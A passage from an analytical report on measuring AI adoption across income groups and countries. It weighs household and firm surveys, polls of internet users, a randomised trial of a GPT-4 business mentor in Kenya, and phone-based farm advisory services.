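Microsoft releases its estimates country by country, so researchers can already compare the World Bank's income groups instead of using the Global South as a whole, whose average could rise while AI use in the poorest countries stayed flat. They would have to keep the list of countries in each group fixed from the first year, or a reclassification like Togo's would look like a change in AI use. They would also need separate figures for the eight East African countries that Microsoft gave one shared estimate in 2025 before they could learn much about the low-income group.

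The most useful single number would be the lag in years, meaning how long ago richer countries had the level of use that poorer ones have now. The lag stays constant if a poorer country is following the same path later, and grows if it is falling further behind. Microsoft's published averages begin in the first half of 2025, when the North was already well past the South's present 16.2 per cent, so they show only that the lag is more than a year. At its recent pace of about 2.8 points a year, the South would take four and a half years to reach the North's current level.

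Depth of use should be tracked separately from the number of users, by following people who joined at the same time. As AI spreads, new users bring simpler questions, so average depth in a poor country could fall because more people were using AI. OpenAI has found that six months after signing up, people send 50 per cent more messages a day than when they started and have tried twice as many kinds of task, but it published these figures only for all users together. Publishing them by income group for each new set of users would show whether people in poorer countries deepen their use as quickly as people in richer ones.

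## Surveys of people and firms

Surveys can collect information on people's income, sex, education and work, which company records seldom show. They can also include people who share a phone or reach AI through a hotline. But the results depend on who answers and how they understand the questions.

A nationally representative survey gives every adult a known chance of taking part. Researchers usually draw villages and city districts at random, then households within each, then one adult per household. They then weight the answers to match the census. If women are 50 per cent of adults but 40 per cent of respondents, each woman's answer counts 1.25 times (50 ÷ 40). Weighting cannot correct for groups missing from the sample, such as people who are offline in a website poll.

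### Gaps within countries

In June 2025 the US Census Bureau asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57 per cent said yes, and that the share varied a great deal between groups:

| Group | Someone in the household had used AI |
|---|---|
| Household income under $25,000 | 40.2% |
| Household income of $150,000 or more | 76.7% |
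| Respondent did not finish high school | 29.6% |
| Respondent finished high school only | 46.1% |
| Respondent has some college education | 55.8% |
| Respondent is unemployed | 44.1% |
| Respondent is employed | 66.7% |

Asking whether anyone in a household has used AI probably exaggerates the income gap. Suppose every American adult has a 45 per cent chance of having used AI, whatever their income. The chance that a household has a user is then 45 per cent for someone living alone, but 70 per cent for a couple (1 − 0.55 × 0.55). Poorer households contain fewer adults on average, so some of the 36-point gap comes from their size. The true effect of household size is smaller than in this example, because partners tend to have similar habits.

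Surveys of individuals also find an income gap, so household size can't fully explain it. Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, analysed answers from about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 teenagers. Higher-income parents used AI more and encouraged their children to use it more, which could pass the gap on to the next generation.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly one in four use them daily. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, gives the exact share as 49 per cent, from interviews with 5,119 adults in February 2026. Illingworth compares this with card data from PNC, an American bank, which show about 2 per cent of households paying for an AI subscription. Those data would not include employers' accounts. Still, if so few Americans pay, the $20 price that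 is out of reach in a low-income country is not what separates most American users from Kenyan ones, since both mostly use free versions.

Trends in Pew Research Center's data on ChatGPT use need care because Pew changed its question in 2026. *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* shows use rising from 34 per cent of adults in 2025 to 44 per cent in 2026. Up to 2025, Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" In 2026 it asked about other chatbots as well. Most of the latest rise is probably real, because use had already risen by 11 points the year before. Use went from 10 to 19 per cent among people aged 65 and over, and from 58 to 61 per cent among those under 30, a change small enough that the new wording could explain it.

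Pakistan, a lower-middle-income country, has much lower use and a wider gap. Gallup Pakistan found in April 2026 that 15 per cent of Pakistanis had used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to CW Pakistan's *Only 15 Percent Of Pakistanis Have Used AI Tools* (2026). Chitral Today's *Around 85% Pakistanis Unfamiliar With AI Tools, Survey Reveals* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of less-educated people had used AI, against 52 per cent of those with higher education. Its headline is wrong, because people can be familiar with AI tools without having used them.

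Pakistan shows how misleading a national average can be. About 52 per cent of highly educated Pakistanis have used AI, roughly the same share as among American adults, compared with 8 per cent of the least educated and 15 per cent of Pakistanis overall. The 44-point gap between the two education groups is larger than the 34-point gap between the average American and the average Pakistani. If everyone in Pakistan belonged to one of these two groups, the highly educated would be about 16 per cent of the population ((15 − 8) ÷ (52 − 8) = 0.16) and more than half of AI users. There is probably a middle group, so the real proportions will differ, but AI use in Pakistan is clearly concentrated in a small educated minority.

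Education is only a rough stand-in for income. Asking about income directly is harder in poor countries than in the United States, because a farming family may sell part of a single yearly harvest, eat the rest and have no payslip. Interviewers there often ask instead about possessions, such as a fridge or a motorbike, or about how often the family went without food. Researchers use the answers to rank households within a country from poorer to richer, but households called "poor" in two different surveys may not be equally poor.

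Surveys of internet use set an upper limit on online AI use in urban and rural areas. The Financial Express' *Deep digital divide persists across Bangladesh* (2026) reports an official survey in which 75.7 per cent of urban people and 43.6 per cent of rural people used the internet. Chatbot use in rural Bangladesh therefore can't exceed 43.6 per cent, not counting people who reach a chatbot by voice call. Even if every internet user used AI, the rate would be 32 percentage points lower in rural areas than in urban ones.

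### Polls of internet users

Several widely reported polls put AI use among internet users in some poorer countries above 90 per cent. MEA Tech Watch's *96% of Bangladeshi Internet Users Now Regularly Use AI* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 Bangladeshi internet users for the mobile operator Telenor Asia. Maputo Fast Forward's *Kenya tops global ranking for Artificial Intelligence use* reports that 97.5 per cent of Kenyan internet users had used an AI tool in the past month. The Kenyan figure comes from the research firm GWI, which questioned more than 240,000 people aged 16 and over in 54 markets.

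| Country | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Internet users aged 16 and over | At least one AI tool in the past month | 97.5% |
| Indonesia | Internet users aged 16 and over | At least one AI tool in the past month | 93.6% |
| United States | Internet users aged 16 and over | At least one AI tool in the past month | 71.5% |
| United Kingdom | Internet users aged 16 and over | At least one AI tool in the past month | 62.8% |
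| Bangladesh | 1,000 internet users | Regular use of AI | 96% |
| South Africa | 1,000 adults, online | Ever used a chatbot | 70% |
| United States | 5,119 adults | Use of chatbots | 49% |
| Pakistan | General population | Use of AI tools | 15% |

Taken at face value, GWI's figures would mean that AI has spread further in Kenya than in the United States. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, points out that another major report puts Kenya at 8.7 per cent. People who are offline explain only part of that difference. If they explained all of it, only about 9 per cent of Kenyans would be online (8.7 ÷ 97.5), but ITU put internet use in 2025 at 23 per cent even in low-income countries, which are poorer than Kenya.

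Much of the rest probably comes from who answers online polls. Nearly everyone in the United States is online, so a poll of internet users there represents the population fairly well. In Kenya, the people who go online often enough to join a research panel are likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than other Kenyan internet users, let alone other Kenyans. The bias grows as internet access falls, which is why these polls can rank poorer countries ahead of richer ones.

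*AI use in SA surges across learning, work, life decisions* (Malinga, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of South African adults had used a chatbot, based on an online survey that Ipsos ran for Google in September and October 2025. Microsoft's estimate of AI use for the second half of 2025 was 21.1 per cent, according to Reframed's *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent*. If a quarter of South African adults were offline and none of them had used a chatbot, the Ipsos figure would fall to 52.5 per cent of all adults (0.75 × 70). Ipsos also counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot, whereas Microsoft estimates use within a period, and its formula has problems too. The true share of South Africans using AI is probably well above 21 per cent and well below 70.

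Some survey figures cannot be true of a whole country. Research Live's *Adoption rates for AI rise worldwide* reports a poll by WIN, a network of market research companies, that put adoption at 97 per cent in India and 74 per cent worldwide. ITU counts 2 billion people offline, and only about half the people in lower-middle-income countries used the internet in 2024. A poll like this may still be useful for following one kind of person over time. WIN's worldwide figure was 62 per cent a year earlier, and a rise of that size would still show up if the poll's bias stayed the same.

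Survey results also depend on how questions describe AI. Gallup, an American polling company separate from Gallup Pakistan, ran test interviews in several countries to find out what people understand by "AI". Most thought of chatbots and left out search tools, smart-home devices and the predictive systems that businesses use. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Gallup concluded that questions should define AI by naming particular tools and uses. The choice of examples then affects how many people count as users. If the list includes the AI summaries that appear above search results, almost anyone who uses a search engine becomes an AI user. A list of three chatbots misses a farmer who gets AI advice through a government hotline.

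### Where there is no survey

No low-income country appears to have published a nationally representative survey that breaks down AI use by household income, although interviewers already visit many of these countries. Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025) draws on 53,444 interviews in 39 African countries, weighted to represent each country's population. On average, 47 per cent of respondents owned a smartphone, 18 per cent owned a computer and 31 per cent used the internet every day. Computer owners were more often men, urban, young, wealthy and well educated, the same groups an online poll is most likely to reach.

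Afrobarometer's smartphone figure is about twice the 24 per cent that GSMA's research arm gave for Africa in 2024. Most of the difference may arise because GSMA divided by the whole population, including children, while Afrobarometer interviews adults, and about half of all Africans are under 20. Afrobarometer also gives every country the same weight. A survey of adults and a count per head of population can differ and both be right, which is easy to miss when AI surveys appear beside AI User Share.

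The first suitable figures for a low-income country will probably come from Rwanda. Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026) describes nationally representative surveys of Kenya and Rwanda, with new questions on how often people use AI, what they use it for, how skilled they think they are, and how they expect it to affect jobs. The surveys also record sex, age, education, income, location and, for the first time, occupation. By June 2026 interviewers had finished in Kenya but were still working in Rwanda, and the data were due later in the year.

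The Kenyan results will show how far off the 97.5 per cent figure is, and whether AI is following the same pattern as the internet there. Research ICT Africa's previous Kenyan report, *Digital Africa post the pandemic*, found that internet access had doubled since 2018 and that the gap between men and women had narrowed significantly, while gaps by income, education and place persisted. If the same holds for AI, a rising national average in Kenya would be good news for women but would be little evidence about the poor.

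Surveys of young people cover some of the countries that national surveys miss. Barford, Mugeere and Occhini surveyed young adults in ten African and South Asian countries and found that people there are generally more hopeful about AI than their Western peers (allAfrica, *What Will AI Do for Us?*, 2026). Vota (2026) reports in *Timor-Leste Youth Are AI-Fluent and AI-Unready at the Same Time* that young people in Timor-Leste use AI more than almost any peer group in Southeast Asia. Neither result can be used as a national figure, because young people everywhere are the first to adopt chatbots. The optimism is also a prediction by people who have not yet seen most of AI's effects.

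### Firms in seven countries

Most paid work in rich countries happens inside firms, so surveys of firms are the other main source. The World Bank's 2026 Enterprise Survey on AI Adoption is the best one for comparing countries, because interviewers asked firms the same questions in the United States and in six developing countries: India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. The World Bank averages the six, giving each country equal weight. In the table, "agents or automation" means AI that carries out tasks independently or runs part of a firm's routine work.

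| | United States | Six developing countries | Difference in points | US rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms, chatbot | 34% | 20% | 14 | 1.7 |
| All firms, agents or automation | 24% | 10% | 14 | 2.4 |
| 5 to 19 workers, chatbot | 24% | 17% | 7 | 1.4 |
| 5 to 19 workers, agents or automation | 14% | 8% | 6 | 1.8 |
| 20 or more workers, chatbot | 51% | 27% | 24 | 1.9 |
| 20 or more workers, agents or automation | 42% | 14% | 28 | 3.0 |

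Small firms in the developing countries are not far behind small American ones, but larger firms are far behind their American counterparts, especially in the more demanding uses. Firm size explains little of the overall gap, at least among the firms in this survey. The figures imply that about 37 per cent of the American firms have 20 or more workers, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Giving the developing countries the American mix of sizes would raise their rate of chatbot use from 20 per cent to only about 21. By contrast, *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that differences in the make-up of firms and workforces account for an important share of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe.

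The samples are small. The World Bank interviewed 1,355 firms in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 392 in the United States and about 360 in each of the other three countries. With 360 firms and a true rate of 20 per cent, chance would often move a simple random sample's result by up to 4 points either way. The 14-point gap in chatbot use is too large to be due to chance, but the true gap between small firms could be much smaller or larger than the 7 points measured.

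In Nigeria, 21 per cent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand had adopted some form of AI, mostly chatbots on a phone. This is encouraging for early adoption, but a chatbot can't do much with accounts that exist only on paper.

In the six developing countries, firms with above-median management practices were also 17 percentage points more likely to use AI, after allowing for country and sector. A firm twice as productive as another is only about 0.8 percentage points more likely to use AI, a much weaker link than the World Bank's text suggests. The chapter states that 1 per cent higher labour productivity goes with a 1.2 per cent higher likelihood of adopting AI, but the coefficient of 1.2 applies to the logarithm of productivity, so a doubling corresponds to 1.2 × 0.69 points. Both findings are correlations and don't establish cause.

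### An index of sophistication

The World Bank also scores how advanced each firm's use is. Its index of AI sophistication has four parts:

- whether the firm uses any AI
- whether it uses agents, process automation or AI-driven robots
- whether it uses them for advanced tasks, such as coding, or in several parts of the business
- whether someone has customised the AI for the firm

The scale sets large American firms at 100. The six developing countries trail the United States by 48 points among firms with 20 or more workers, which would put them at about half the American level. The gap is 13 points among smaller firms.

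If the four parts counted equally, a wholesaler in Nairobi that uses a free chatbot to write letters would score 25, and a delivery company whose custom-built agent plans routes, answers customers and chases unpaid bills would score 100. The difference is informative, but the index measures how complex a firm's use of AI is, not how useful it is. If the wholesaler's letters brought in new customers and the delivery company's agent kept sending vans to the wrong address, the wholesaler would have gained more.

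The first part of the index is adoption itself, so a low national score can mean fewer adopters, shallower use or both. Dividing the share of firms using agents or automation by the share using chatbots roughly separates the two. Among larger firms this gives 0.82 in the United States (42 ÷ 51) and 0.52 in the developing countries (14 ÷ 27). Among small firms the figures are 0.58 and 0.47. So larger firms in the developing countries are less likely to use AI, and those that do seem to use it less deeply. For small firms the evidence of a difference in depth is thin. The World Bank sees the same pattern in earlier technologies.

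### Who the survey leaves out

None of the six developing countries is low-income. Mexico and Thailand were upper-middle-income and the other four were lower-middle-income under the thresholds that applied until June 2026. The survey therefore provides no evidence about firms in low-income countries such as Malawi or Rwanda.

The survey also covers only a minority of workers in the countries where it took place. In India, it includes only registered establishments with five or more employees in manufacturing, construction and some services (World Bank, 2026), which leaves out farms and unregistered businesses. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 per cent of workers are in businesses with fewer than 10 people, and more than half work for themselves. The Kenyan sample would not include Akinyi, who works alone.

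Suppose 15 per cent of a country's workers are in the kind of firm that the survey covers, and a quarter of those, or about 4 per cent of all workers, work for a firm that uses AI. If 2 per cent of the other workers use AI for work, the national total is about 5 per cent. If 20 per cent do, it is about 21 per cent. The survey results would be the same in both cases. Among the firms covered, smaller ones are less likely to use AI, so the lower total looks more likely, but a trader can open a free chatbot without asking a manager or an IT department.

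The results may also be biased by which firms stayed in the sample. Interviewers telephoned firms that had already taken part in a longer World Bank survey, and in India they completed 1,355 interviews from an original sample of 10,479 firms. The World Bank adjusts its weights so that the smaller group still represents the original one, but this corrects only for differences it can observe, such as size and sector. It would not remove the bias if managers who were curious about AI were more willing to take the call.

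### Why other surveys give such different rates

Around the same time, researchers at three central banks and an Australian university found far higher use in rich countries. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. According to the NBER's summary of their work, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), 69 per cent of businesses reported using some AI, including 78 per cent in the United States and 59 per cent in Australia.

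The executives' survey and the World Bank's must be measuring different things, because the World Bank's American figure is 34 per cent, less than half the executives' 78. Comparing that 69 per cent with the World Bank's 20 per cent therefore doesn't show that firms in rich countries are more than three times as likely to use AI. The US Census Bureau's figure is lower still. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025) describes the bureau's survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in producing goods or services. In 2024 about 5 to 6 per cent said they had.

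| American firms | Date | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | 2024 | AI in producing goods or services | 5–6% |
| World Bank survey, five or more workers | 2026 | A chatbot in business operations | 34% |
| Survey of senior executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | Any current use of AI | 78% |

Growth in AI use between 2024 and 2026 explains part of the difference between the first row and the others, but the definition explains more. An accountancy firm whose staff draft emails with ChatGPT would probably answer no to the Census Bureau's question, since the emails aren't what it sells, and yes to the other two. "Any use of AI" also includes fraud detection, translation and image recognition, which a question about chatbots misses. In the executives' survey, the most common use was generating text, at 41 per cent of firms, which is much closer to the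 World Bank's figure.

The result can also change substantially depending on whether a survey counts firms or workers. In the World Bank's American sample, 24 per cent of small firms and 51 per cent of larger ones use chatbots, and the overall rate is 34 per cent when every firm counts equally. If firms were instead weighted by their number of workers, and the larger firms employed 90 per cent of all workers, the rate would be 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 51, or about 48 per cent.

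European figures vary just as widely. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports a European Central Bank study in which around 70 per cent of some 6,000 euro-area firms used AI to some degree in 2025, but only 7 per cent called their use significant. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the rate at 20 per cent for the same year, based on questions about a list of specific AI technologies. The "significant" figure may be the most useful of the three for judging benefits, though each manager decides what "significant" means.

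Survey respondents can be wrong about their own firms. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) use American census data to find that workers can use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and that firms can adopt it without their workers using it. An owner in Lagos may not know that her bookkeeper checks every invoice with a free chatbot, so a survey of managers would miss this use, while a survey of workers would catch it.

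### Firms that investors chose

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, surveyed over 2,200 firms in more than 85 countries in June 2025. According to the World Bank's *How AI travels*, about 40 per cent used AI. Nearly a quarter of all the firms used it both internally and in their products, 9 per cent only internally and 7 per cent only in their products.

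The 40 per cent rate is twice that in the six-country survey, and was recorded about nine months earlier. The sample almost certainly explains the difference. Every firm had backing from the IFC, directly or through an investment fund, and investors pick firms that they expect to grow. The sample also included many technology companies. Of the firms that the IFC classes as digital, 64 per cent used AI, against 16 per cent of the rest, so an average of 40 per cent means that half the sample was digital. If digital firms were 5 per cent of the total, which is still too high for most poor countries, the average would fall to about 18 per cent (0.05 × 64 + 0.95 × 16).

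The survey is more useful for comparing the firms in it. Of those founded before 2000, 10 per cent used AI, compared with more than half of those founded after 2015. Adoption was lowest in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East, and reached roughly half in Latin America and in the emerging economies of Europe and Central Asia. Sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, therefore lagged even among firms that had attracted international investors. East Asia ranked lower than in other surveys, and the IFC suspects that its portfolio has too few firms from the region's advanced technology centres.

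Surveys find the lowest rate of AI use when they don't ask about AI and count only the firms that mention it. Nguyen (2026), in *Aging Economies and AI Adoption*, used the World Bank's standard Enterprise Surveys from 2022 to 2025, which covered 89,380 firms in 144 countries. Interviewers asked firms whether they had introduced a new or improved process and, if so, to describe it. Nguyen used a language model, Claude, to identify descriptions that mentioned AI, automation or robots. Of all the firms surveyed, 1,656 (1.9 per cent) gave such a description, and only 221 (about one in 400) explicitly mentioned AI.

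Most of those interviews took place before chatbots were common in business, and a manager who uses one for letters is unlikely to call it a new process. The 1.9 per cent is therefore closer to a count of firms where AI or automation changed the work enough for someone to mention it unprompted, and is not an estimate of how many firms use AI. Nguyen's data have one advantage over every other firm survey here, because they include low-income countries and more than 16,000 firms in Sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank telephoned firms from these same surveys for its 2026 AI sample, so it already has a list of firms to call in some of the countries where nobody has yet asked about AI directly.

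## Field experiments with small businesses and farmers

Surveys can count the firms that use AI, but a randomised trial is needed to find out whether AI makes them more money. A team in Kenya ran such a trial in 2023 and believes it was the first to test generative AI among people and firms in a developing economy.

### An AI business mentor in Kenya

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited business owners through Facebook adverts for a short paid survey. The adverts did not mention AI, so they did not especially attract people keen on it. The 640 owners who entered the trial had passed attention checks and completed three surveys over three months. They ran fast-food stalls, clothes shops, poultry farms and cybercafes, and their profits averaged 19,550 shillings a month, or about $120.

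These were not typical Kenyan traders. Their average age was 26, two-thirds were men, and only one in ten had never been to college. How familiar they were with AI is unclear. According to the trial's online appendix, 36 per cent used ChatGPT at least once a week, but according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' later article in MIT Sloan Management Review, 80 per cent had never used any generative AI. If the first figure is right, many owners in the comparison group already had a similar tool, and the trial probably understates the effect of having AI compared with having none.

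The mentor was a WhatsApp contact that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its instructions were to advise Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money, so it would suggest a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than venture capital. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the entrepreneur could type a number to learn more about any of them.

A computer assigned 322 owners to the mentor and 318 to a comparison group, after sorting everyone by sex and past performance to make the groups similar. The mentor group had free, unlimited use and regular reminders. The comparison group received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization and reminders to read them. Earlier research had found that such guides have almost no effect, so they served as a placebo. They also gave the comparison group similar attention, which might by itself make people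 think harder about their business.

Over the next two months, Otis and colleagues surveyed both groups four more times about their weekly and monthly revenue and profit. They combined these four measures into one index, measured in standard deviations, and capped extreme values so that a few very large businesses could not determine the result. Ninety-seven per cent of participants completed all four surveys.

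| Group | Effect of the mentor (standard deviations) | 95 per cent confidence interval | Change in revenue and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | About 8% lower |
| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% higher |

The average is close to zero because the gains and losses nearly cancel: (−0.09 + 0.19) ÷ 2 = 0.05. Average monthly profits after the trial began were 25,987 shillings with the mentor and 25,699 without it, a difference of 1 per cent. But profits became more spread out in the mentor group relative to the comparison group. The standard deviation of monthly profits was 3 per cent larger in the mentor group before the trial and 22 per cent larger afterwards.

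The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, because the confidence interval for the gain just includes zero. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that weaker owners did nearly 10 per cent worse and that stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%". The researchers registered the comparison of strong and weak businesses before they saw the results, so they did not choose it for its striking answer. They had also planned to compare men with women and frequent ChatGPT users with others, and found no clear difference in either case.

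Summaries of the trial can be more favorable than its results. The World Bank first describes the mentor as improving business performance, though not for less profitable businesses, and mentions only some pages later that those businesses did worse.

### Why weaker businesses lost

Otis and colleagues examined the messages and found little evidence that weaker owners used the mentor less or asked it worse questions. About 88 per cent of weaker owners and 84 per cent of stronger ones asked at least one question, and the median owner in each group sent about nine messages. The team also trained a program to guess from the questions whether an owner was strong or weak. It was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and did no better with the mentor's answers.

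Stronger and weaker owners with the mentor made different changes to their businesses. In the surveys, owners described recent changes in their own words, and Otis and colleagues searched these descriptions for discounts and advertising. They found them in 41 per cent of answers from weaker owners without the mentor and about 53 per cent from weaker owners with it. Stronger owners with the mentor described more unusual changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe or finding another source of power during blackouts. The researchers conclude that both groups received a mixture of good and bad advice, and that stronger owners were better at choosing from it.

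This is plausible but less certain than the effect itself, because the experiment randomly assigned the mentor but not the advice that owners followed. The team's first draft, from February 2024, blamed the losses on weaker owners asking for help with harder problems, but the published version dropped that explanation. Among stronger owners without the mentor, 55 per cent mentioned discounts or advertising, about the same share as among weaker owners with it, so cutting prices is not in itself a sign of a failing business.

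Discounts may hurt weaker businesses more, so the same advice to cut prices could suit one trader and ruin another. Suppose two traders each sell an item for 100 shillings and cut the price by 5. If the first pays 60 for the item, her profit falls from 40 to 35, and she needs about 14 per cent more sales to make up for it. If the second pays 90, her profit falls from 10 to 5, and she has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit as before.

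A poor country's least successful traders may do worse than the weaker half in this trial, most of whom had been to college, or they may ignore a chatbot's advice and lose nothing. The trial can't show which, because it enrolled few people like Akinyi and no one without a smartphone.

### Newer trials

Otis and colleagues could not say whether better design or more training would help weaker owners choose well. Several trials under way are relevant to that question, though none appears to have published results yet.

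The largest of these experiments is in Tanzania. In *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026) describe a trial of Ask Viamo Anything, the voice hotline that works on any phone. They assigned 3,000 business owners and aspiring entrepreneurs, half of them women, to four equal groups, which received recorded lessons on credit, the AI assistant in Kiswahili, both, or neither. People with the assistant got five free calls a month for six months. The participants are probably much closer to the typical self-employed worker than the Kenyan sample was. Comparing the assistant with recorded lessons shows whether AI adds anything to a simpler service.

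The trial will be less informative about weekly income, which the researchers treat as an exploratory outcome. The main outcomes are borrowing, financial knowledge and confidence. The researchers plan about 300 follow-up interviews per group, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations. The Kenyan mentor's effect on weaker businesses was a loss of 0.09 standard deviations, and a loss of that size in Tanzania would probably go unnoticed.

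Anderson and colleagues (2026) are testing an LLM-based mentor in Kampala that focuses on understanding customers and finding demand (*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*). *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* measures sales, profits and employment in unregistered businesses. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) tests a short online course that teaches owners basic business practices and how to use generative AI. If the course helps weaker owners more than a chatbot alone did in Kenya, that would support the view that the weaker owners there lacked judgement.

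The World Bank also cites two studies of better-equipped firms. In Czechia, a programme of training, peer learning and exposure to AI tools raised AI adoption by 26 per cent and increased firms' growth, though new business contacts may account for some of that growth. Among start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, sharing examples of how other firms in the same accelerator programme used AI raised adoption by 44 per cent and almost doubled revenue. Accelerators choose start-ups for their potential to grow, so this result is a poor guide to what the same help would do for a small trader such as a soap seller.

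Very poor people will use a chatbot if offered one. The charity GiveDirectly gave 832 people in rural Rwanda access to a WhatsApp chatbot, alongside cash transfers of about $1,000. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* reports 21,000 messages in about six months, roughly 25 for each person offered the chatbot, on topics from business to family conflicts. The message count is evidence of demand, but not of higher incomes.

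### Farm advice by phone

Farmers in poor countries have long depended on government advisers, who are scarce. In India, there is one for about every 5,000 farmers. Several services now give advice by phone, and the World Bank reports large gains from them. How much those gains mean depends on whom the farmers were compared with:

| Service | Reach | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
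| Ama Krushi, Odisha, India | Over 7 million farmers | Better practices and harvests, fewer severe crop losses | A randomly chosen group |
| Virtual Agronomist, seven African countries | 200,000 plots | Yields 1.4 to 1.9 times as high | Neighbours who did not use it |
| NextGen, Ethiopia | Over 50,000 farmers | Wheat yields 38% higher | Standard fertiliser advice |
| Monsoon forecasts, 13 Indian states | 38 million farmers | Correct forecast of a pause in the rains | The rain that fell |

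The Virtual Agronomist has the most impressive results but the weakest comparison. Farmers chose whether to use it, and the World Bank warns that those who did may have differed from their neighbours in other ways. iSDA, which runs the service, reports that profits were 2.7 to 4.7 times as high as before farmers used it, but better weather or prices could account for some of that. The World Bank calls the Ethiopian result the clearest illustration of what advice for a particular plot can add, but doesn't explain how the comparison farmers were chosen.

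Ama Krushi has the strongest evidence, but it may not be evidence about AI. The service began in 2018 with advice over the phone, including recorded voice messages, and added AI later. Its randomised trial therefore probably says more about cheap phone advice in general. The World Bank puts the benefits at 9 to 15 times the cost, which sounds enormous until one looks at the cost. Delivering the advice takes as little as $0.15 per farmer a year, so the benefit at that price is:

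- At a ratio of 9 to 1: 9 × $0.15 = $1.35 per farmer a year
- At a ratio of 15 to 1: 15 × $0.15 = $2.25 per farmer a year

Spending $1 million to produce $9 million to $16 million in benefits for 7 million farmers is well worth it for a government, but $2 a year would not lift any farmer out of poverty. A claim that AI is transforming farmers' lives also needs evidence of the gain per household, because a benefit-cost ratio measures only whether the money was well spent.

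Generative AI could give more specific advice than a recorded message, but the World Bank estimates that it costs less than $1 *per interaction*. If each interaction cost 10 cents, ten questions a year would cost $1, nearly seven times as much as the phone service, so the advice would have to be worth more to achieve the same ratio of benefits to costs. Bad advice also does more harm in farming than in many other uses, since a wrong pesticide dose can destroy a crop that a family was going to eat. The World Bank's account doesn't separate the results for stronger and weaker farmers, so its overall results for these services could hide a pattern like the one in Kenya.

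### The monsoon forecasts of 2025

In May and June 2025, 38 million farmers received the Indian government's AI-based monsoon forecasts by text message, two to four weeks before the rains were due, according to Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India Kharif 2025*. A 2024 pilot had reached 9.45 million farmers in five states. Agri Times (2026) describes the forecasting model as a blend of two AI weather models and 125 years of Indian rainfall records. Because text messages work on any phone, this is one of the few AI projects that could reach so many people without smartphones.

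Farmers had no other forecast of that year's pause in the monsoon, according to the Innovation Commission for Climate Change, Food Security, and Agriculture's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). The commission is not an independent judge, because its secretariat is based at the Development Innovation Lab, whose Indian branch helped to run the project. Anyone can check a forecast against the weather, but one good season is a small sample.

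The benefit to farmers depends on three numbers multiplied together:

total gain = farmers reached × share who changed a decision × average gain from the change

Only the number of farmers, 38 million, is well established. If 2 per cent of them changed a decision and gained $10 each, the total gain was $7.6 million. If 30 per cent did and gained $50 each, it was $570 million. A forecast can only help a farmer who learns something new from it and can act on it, so multiplying all 38 million by the World Bank's maximum of $560 per small farmer in Telangana, which gives $21 billion, would wildly overstate the total. Asking farmers afterwards whether they changed their plans would help estimate the share who did, though some would say yes out of politeness and others would have changed their plans anyway.

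The government could measure the gain by picking some sub-districts at random to receive the messages a year later than others, then comparing what farmers in each group planted, spent and earned. Evidence Action names the Development Innovation Lab's Indian branch as the evaluation partner for Telangana's newer AI advisories. That is better than no evaluation, but an evaluator with no part in the earlier forecasts would be more convincing.

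### Why trials in offices find larger gains

Far more research exists on office workers, mostly in rich countries. The World Bank lists nine studies and gives a range of gains from about 6 to 88 per cent. The top figure comes from a survey that asked software engineers how productive they felt, and the list mixes several kinds of measurement:

| Workers | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
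| Software engineers | Their own opinion of their productivity | 88% higher |
| Software developers | Time per programming task | 56% less |
| Professionals doing simple writing | Time per task | 40% less |
| Consultants | Output | 39% higher |
| Economic forecasters | Accuracy of predictions | 24–28% better |
| Customer-support agents | Output | 15% higher |
| Staff at 66 large firms | Time spent on email | 12% less |
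| Creative writers | Novelty and usefulness of their writing | 6–7% higher |

The ninth study found that AI navigation narrowed the productivity gap between skilled and less skilled taxi drivers by 14 per cent.

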